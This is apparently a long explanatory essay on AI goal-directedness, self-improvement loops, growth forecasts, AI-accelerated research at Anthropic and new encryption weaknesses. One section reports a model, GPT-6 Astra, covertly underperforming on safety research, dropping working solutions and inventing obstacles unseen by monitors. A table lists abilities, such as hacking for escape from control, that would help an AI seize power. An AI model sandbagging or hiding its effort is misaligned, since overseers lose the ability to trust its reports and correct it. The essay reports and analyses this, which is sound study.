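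Mona had a similar problem. It ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Some days it ordered too much bread, and on other days it ordered bread too late, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Andon Labs blamed the model's limited context, since Mona forgot past orders when they dropped out of it.

Neither business had made a profit when reporters last checked:

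| Business | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco shop | About $13,000 lost | About $60,000 of the $100,000 left in September |
| Stockholm café | $5,700 in sales and more than $16,000 spent by May | Still no profit in November, with fewer than 10 purchases on most days |

The early San Francisco figure comes from Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*, and the later one from SFGate's account of a visit, quoted on Slashdot. Huxiu gives a larger loss, $62,000 in four months, perhaps because it counts costs such as the $7,500 monthly rent differently. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that on many days running the model costs at least as much as the café takes in.

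These losses are weak evidence about AI in general. Many new shops run by people lose money in their first year, and nobody ran a comparable shop with a human manager. Luna also uses Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is well behind the best models of late 2026. The details of how Luna managed the shop are more informative than its finances. A clerk told IEEE Spectrum that it was "almost like I'm running the store" alongside an AI with a checklist, though he also called Luna a "decent manager". Luna kept mistaking an electrical cover for a loose coaster and asking him to remove it.

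The results on inferring unstated goals are mixed. Luna was flexible when employees needed time off, which Andon Labs may well have wanted. But a shop's owners also want someone to deal with an employee who is nearly always late, and Luna needed a hint to do that. The trials found no evidence of a system originating final goals. Luna never decided that the shop should have a purpose other than profit, and a manager who did would have failed the test Andon Labs had set.

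### Ability and effort

When an agent does badly, it may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not apply it to the goal. Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues separate the two in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025). They have a model do a task made of several parts, such as measuring blocks with an unreliable instrument and then building a tower from the best ones. They also test each part alone, and use those results to calculate how well the model could do if it applied everything it can do. In simplified form, the measure is

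goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (possible score − random score)

Suppose a model would score 20 points by acting at random and could score 80, judging by its performance on the separate parts of the task, but actually scores 50. Its goal-directedness is (50 − 20)/(80 − 20), or 0.5. A weaker model that could score only 50, and did, would have a goal-directedness of 1, even though it built the same tower.

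Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and found that most were not fully goal-directed. Each model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and changed only moderately when the model was told to try harder. The study measured only how models pursue goals they are given. Its results also suggest that saying LLMs "lack persistent goals" is too blunt, since goal-directedness comes in degrees and differs between models.

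In November 2026 OpenAI reported a more troubling gap between what a model could do and what it did. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* describes GPT-6 Astra abandoning working solutions and inventing obstacles without telling the researchers. On matched coding tasks, Astra completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as capabilities research, and about 10% when OpenAI presented it as safety research. If the 16% reflects Astra's ability, it did less than two-thirds of what it could on the safety version. The older GPT-5.6 Sol performed essentially the same on both versions.

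This is primarily a failure to pursue a given goal, but it is also the nearest thing in the evidence to a model acting on a goal of its own, because the drop accompanied the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI says that for many of them an open refusal would arguably have been right. A person who quietly did bad work on a project they considered wrong would be acting on their own values, wherever those values came from.

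That reading is uncertain. OpenAI found that the gap grew during reinforcement learning but did not find the exact cause, and a learned reluctance about certain topics could produce the same results without any goal. Astra also held back only on work that people had given it. A final goal should affect other behaviour too, for example by leading a model to look for chances to advance the goal during unrelated tasks. But OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance, so a failure to notice such behaviour would not be strong evidence that it never happens.

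## How general abilities would change the world, and how fast

An AI system can change the world without having goals of its own, because people can give it ambitious ones. How much the world changes depends on what the system can do, how many copies people can run, and how much of the work has to wait for things AI can't speed up.

### Six abilities with large effects

*Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group post about a chapter of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), lists six abilities that Bostrom says would be especially useful to an AI trying to take control of the world. He calls them superpowers, meaning that the system is far better at them than anyone else at the time. A company or government would also gain a great deal from an obedient system with these abilities, so the list is relevant even if the AI isn't hostile.

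| Ability | What it offers | Why breadth matters |
|---|---|---|
| Improving its own intelligence | More capable successors | Building a model takes new ideas, code, data and a sense of which results to trust |
| Strategy | Ways to reach distant goals and overcome opposition | A plan to reroute a country's trade involves law, shipping and politics |
| Persuasion | Support from people | Convincing an engineer takes engineering as well as charm |
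| Hacking | Money, computers, escape from control | A break-in may combine a software flaw with a well-judged email to an employee |
| Technology research | Weapons and surveillance, but also medicines | A new battery needs chemistry, a factory process and a buyer |
| Economic production | Money to spend on everything else | A business has to buy, sell, hire and keep accounts |

A system might not need all six abilities from the start. An AI that was very good at AI research could give itself social skills, for example. The discussion of *Superintelligence 8* on LessWrong treats self-improvement as probably the most important of the six, but points out that other abilities could substitute for it. A very persuasive system could get human researchers to improve it, and one that made enough money could pay them to do so.

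This is a good argument against assuming that an AI must be fully general before it has large effects. But each of these exchanges requires some competence outside the system's speciality. For example, an AI that was superb at hacking but didn't know how to hire anyone couldn't turn stolen money into research.

### Copies, speed and shared lessons

Training a surgeon takes more than a decade, and training a second one takes just as long. But once developers have trained an AI system, a second copy needs only the computing power to run it. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) adds that employers have to choose among people who vary widely in skill and diligence, while a company can pick its best AI system and copy only that one.

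Software can also work faster and longer than people. A copy that ran day and night at ten times human speed would do as much work in one year as a person does in about 44, at 2,000 hours a year. Copies can share lessons too, because an improvement to a model's weights reaches all of them at once. Today's models mostly don't learn from their work in this way, though they can read each other's notes. Copies also share faults, so if one misreads a tax rule, the others probably will too.

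Copying makes breadth more valuable. Extra copies of a translation system are useful only until there is nothing left to translate, while copies of a general system could switch to other work, such as looking for a vaccine. Hardware limits the number of copies. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most about 100 million AI workers if each needed as much computation as a human brain.

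### Research that speeds up research

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good concluded that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion."

Karnofsky's argument in *The Most Important Century*, a 2021 series of essays, requires less of AI. The AI only has to automate the work that advances science and technology, even if it can't do other jobs. Until now, the number of researchers has depended on how many people there are and how many of them a society can train. If AI did the research, a society could get more researchers by building more computers, and those researchers could then discover how to build better computers.

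Whether such a loop speeds up or dies out depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In one common form, it is

growth rate of technology = c × R^λ / A^β

- A is the level of technology. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues use algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much computing power to train an equally capable model.
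- R is research effort.
- λ (lambda) describes how much extra effort helps. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances.
- c is a constant.

The ratio λ/β is the return to research, the number of doublings of technology that each doubling of research effort eventually yields. Suppose AI does all the research, its total effort grows in proportion to A, λ is 1, and the first doubling takes a year. If β is 0.5, the return is 2, and the next three doublings take about 8.5, 6 and 4 months. Infinitely many doublings would fit into less than three and a half years, though a real system would hit a physical limit first. If β is 2, the return is 0.5, and the next two doublings take two years and then four. Good's "unquestionably" is therefore too strong, because progress could slow down even if machines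 did all the research on their successors.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) argues that AI has to become more efficient to run as well as more capable. Greater efficiency acts like population growth, because the same computers can then run more automated researchers. In the paper's model, a fixed number of automated researchers can't sustain exponential progress.

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to measure the loop in which better AI speeds up AI research. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so they estimated that efficiency grows about in proportion to effort. Gaining one point on Epoch AI's capabilities index takes roughly 15% more algorithmic efficiency, and so roughly 15% more research effort. If a model that is one point better makes AI research at least 15% more productive, each gain is enough to produce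 the next, even with no additional people or chips. They estimated that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared, and that this figure is rising. By this very rough calculation, the loop existed in September 2026 but was not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

Even a self-sustaining loop might not speed up most of the economy if AI kept improving mainly at work that is easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish a narrow acceleration, in the abilities useful for improving algorithms, from a broad one that also raises economic output. They also expect progress to come in spurts, since some gains are limited. For example, if software already runs at half its maximum possible speed, AI can double its speed only once.

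### The parts that stay slow

If AI makes a share p of a job s times faster and the rest goes at its old speed, the whole job gets faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

According to Amdahl's law, the part of a job that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole job can go. If AI does 90% of a 1,000-hour job 100 times faster, those 900 hours shrink to 9, but the other 100 remain, so the job takes 109 hours and goes about 9 times faster. If AI does 99% of the job at that speed, it takes just under 20 hours and goes about 50 times faster.

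| Share of the job that AI speeds up | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 100 times faster | AI is a million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Once a system is fast, breadth therefore matters much more than further speed. If an AI can do 90% of a job, making it another 10,000 times faster hardly helps, but extending it to nine-tenths of the remaining work speeds up the whole job by another factor of five. A narrow system can be very fast and still make little difference to the whole job.

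Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human code review became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of the company's code. In cyber defence, fixing software vulnerabilities became the slow part after the company's Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious ones in a few weeks.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to whole economies in 2017. When machines make something cheaply, people usually spend a smaller share of their income on it, as has happened with food. Spending shifts to things that machines haven't made cheaper, and growth then depends on how fast those improve. In their model, an economy can automate nearly everything and still grow at an ordinary pace. If AI automates research itself, growth can keep accelerating under some conditions.

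But Amdahl's law may be too pessimistic about an economy, because people can move to the slow tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu work through a case in which AI supplies unlimited amounts of 90% of the economy's tasks. Output would rise tenfold if everyone stayed in the same job, and 100-fold if everyone moved to the remaining 10%, because ten times as many people would be doing those tasks. The 100-fold figure is an upper limit, since no AI is unlimited and people need time to retrain. Erdil and Besiroglu also concede that nobody knows what share of tasks would be hard to automate.

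Economists disagree about how long such bottlenecks would last. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Tom Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks, as long as AI takes over new tasks fast enough. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) considers the case where machines can never do some essential physical task affordably. The economy would then always need people, even with unlimited computing power.

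Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* also asks how much extra intelligence helps when something else is scarce. He calls this the marginal return to intelligence and lists five things that limit it:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells and animals grow at their own pace
- missing data
- systems too complex or chaotic to predict
- human constraints, such as laws and people's reluctance to change their habits
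- the laws of physics.

Amodei expects a very capable AI to get around some of these limits over time, for instance by designing laboratory experiments to answer questions that now require human trials. He guesses that AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. By Amdahl's law, that tenfold speedup is the most possible if a tenth of the work keeps its old pace, so his guess assumes that AI will transform nearly all of biological research, including most of the slow parts. Anthropic is more cautious about other areas of life, noting that more intelligence "can't hold elections sooner than a constitution dictates".

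### Explosive growth, small gains or normal technology

Forecasts of AI's economic effect differ enormously. Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy considers explosive growth, in which the world economy grows by more than 30% a year. At 30%, output would multiply about 14-fold in a decade. The economist Daron Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), expects AI to add at most 0.66% to productivity over a decade.

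In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) attribute the difference between high and low forecasts largely to whether forecasters expect AGI. AI researchers generally do, while most economists don't, and the low forecasts cover only models like GPT-4.

The argument for explosive growth comes from history. For thousands of years, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again, so growth slowly accelerated. This feedback loop broke when people in richer countries began having fewer children. AI workers could restore it, because an economy can turn output into computers much more reliably than into people.

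Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that 1% more research effort in the American economy eventually raises productivity by about 0.32%. If 1% more machines and AI workers raised output by more than 0.68%, the two effects together would exceed 1%, and growth would keep accelerating. A second identical factory with its own AI workers should produce about as much as the first, so 1% more of both should raise output by about 1%, well above the 0.68% needed.

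They also show that growth could reach 30% a year without any new ideas if a society saved about 20% of its income and AI workers cost about $15,000 each. They roughly estimated that cost from the price of enough computing power to match a brain. If a brain does ten times as much computation as they assumed, growth that fast looks unlikely at 2023 prices. Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. They report that Davidson estimated a 30% chance this century, given sufficiently advanced AI.

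Acemoglu gets his figure by multiplication:

1. Tasks that account for about 20% of the economy are exposed to AI.
2. Firms will find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within ten years, which comes to 4.6% of the economy.
3. AI will cut the cost of those tasks by about 14%.
4. The total gain is 14.4% of 4.6%, or 0.66%.

He then lowers the estimate to less than 0.53%, because the later tasks will be harder to automate than the early ones.

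Believers in explosive growth reply that the inputs treat AI as a limited tool. If it could do half of all tasks and halve their cost, the same multiplication would give 25%. The first two inputs already look dated, since one comes from judgments about what GPT-4 could help with and the other from a study of computer vision. Acemoglu also deliberately left out new discoveries, because he doubted that AI would transform science within ten years. Adoption may be slow enough to prove him right about most firms, but his result is better evidence about the tools of 2024 than about general systems.

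In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using them, and organisations and laws adapt. These steps happen at different speeds. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity because their owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AGI is not a milestone, since no level of ability would produce sudden economic effects.

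A general system could spread faster than electric motors did because it could help install itself. It could write the software that connects it to a company's records and train the staff to use it. It could also take over a remote worker's job without any changes to the company, as a new employee would. New firms could build their operations around AI from the start.

Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that learning to use a system safely often takes longer than installing it. A hospital has to learn from experience when a system makes dangerous mistakes, and patients will accept only so much harm while the hospital learns. Erdil and Besiroglu respond to a related argument about regulation by pointing to England, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution. Smugglers defeated the bans, and Parliament eventually repealed them. This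 shows that valuable technology gets past legal barriers, but it is weaker evidence that this happens quickly, since the bans lasted for decades.

Amdahl's law helps to separate these disagreements. Narayanan and Kapoor think the slow share of most work is large and will stay large, while Davidson thinks a general system would keep reducing it. They could disagree about this even if they agreed completely about how clever the system is.

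### Acceleration inside Anthropic

AI should speed up AI research if it speeds up any work, because the research is digital, many results are easy to check, and researchers are eager to adopt new tools. From August to October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks investigating whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the team reviewed internal data on released and unreleased models and interviewed about 15 employees.

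They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Faster growth in training compute did not explain it, and METR's tentative guess was that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, highlights another conclusion, that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI building better AI.)

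The doubling is uncertain. Lorica notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Outsiders therefore cannot check part of the case themselves, though METR was free to reach a less striking conclusion.

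AI progress has sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. METR's comparison period began just before that change, so the recent doubling is in addition to that earlier speedup.

Doubling overall progress takes far more than doubling researchers' output, and Cotra (2026) calculates how much more in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

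1. AI improves through more training compute and better algorithms. If only the algorithms speed up, they must improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
2. Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises the requirement to perhaps ten times.

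Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, close to Cotra's figure. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimates that only about five times is required, and casts doubt on a claim by Anthropic that implies about 40. If Cotra is right, researchers are working ten times as fast while AI improves only twice as fast, so a severe bottleneck is already limiting progress.

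Davidson draws a similar lesson in *Updates from METR report* (2026). Progress doubled without a matching increase in computing power, which rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute for experiments would block any speed-up, though compute could still run short later. He greatly changed his estimate of how soon AI will automate AI research, but only moderately changed his estimate of whether an intelligence explosion would follow.

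Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of its AI research Claude does. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the method, and *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports the results. In August 2026 Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of the work from a high-level instruction while people supervised. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously.

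The rise is striking, though the 26% figure itself is uncertain. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks, had Claude investigate how people did each one, and had a separate copy of Claude rate the result. Models may overrate their own contribution. If the ratings were equally inflated in February and August, the increase would still be informative.

Anthropic's experiments suggest that AI can do some parts of research, while others still need people. *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which the company gave models code that trains a small AI and asked them to make it run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. In a separate project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, two researchers closed 23% of the gap between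 the worst and best possible results in about a week. Claude agents closed 97% for about $18,000, but their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

Choosing what to do next is harder. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course and asked models for a better next step. A judging model preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. For moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Globaia, summarizing METR's findings, says AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself.

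This is evidence of rapid change in one kind of work. It shows that AI can speed up a job considerably before it can do the whole job. It is weaker evidence of broad change, because METR measured improvement mainly on tasks with clear answers, and AI companies face unusually few of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

METR wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. On 10 November, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for dramatically accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

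### Productivity and jobs

The rest of the economy shows much less change. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8% over the next three years, which is well above Acemoglu's pace but far below explosive growth.

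Executives may not notice gains that workers keep for themselves. Workers may also think AI is helping them when it isn't. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a great deal since, but the trial is a good reason to be careful with self-reports, including those from Anthropic's staff.

Studies of AI's effect on employment mostly cover the weaker models of 2023 to 2025. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to AI to official records and found that chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours by the end of 2024. Users said chatbots saved them about 3% of their time.

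Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found a larger effect in American payroll data in 2025. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had not fallen. Young workers may be easier to replace because they do more of the well-defined tasks, while experienced workers know things that nobody has written down. But technology firms had also hired too many people during the pandemic, and it is difficult to separate the effect of AI from the cutbacks that followed.

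These results support Narayanan and Kapoor so far. They don't refute Davidson, because his forecast is about AI that can replace people at most tasks, and none of the systems in these studies could do that. If he is right, the statistics could change little until AI takes over the last few slow parts of many jobs, and then change quickly.

### New encryption standards

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* does not name the algorithms or disclose the methods. The companies said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both brought their own switch to those standards forward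 to the first half of 2027.

Governments had started to react before the announcement. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that on 2 December the National Security Agency had urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" the same switch. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was valid and concerned algorithms currently in use.

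The ability to find such a weakness may be quite narrow, since the problem is mainly mathematical. Its effects are broad because banks, hospitals and armies all depend on the same kind of mathematics. This supports Karnofsky's point that AI can have enormous effects without being able to do most jobs.

It also shows that responding to a discovery can take much longer than making it. Even the two companies that found the weaknesses, which have some of the world's best engineers and AI systems, expect to take months to change their own systems. Other organisations have to find every place where they use the old algorithms, wait for suppliers to update equipment, and test the replacements without interrupting payments or medical care. AI can help with much of this work, but some changes, such as replacing a chip in a payment terminal, can't be made by rewriting software.
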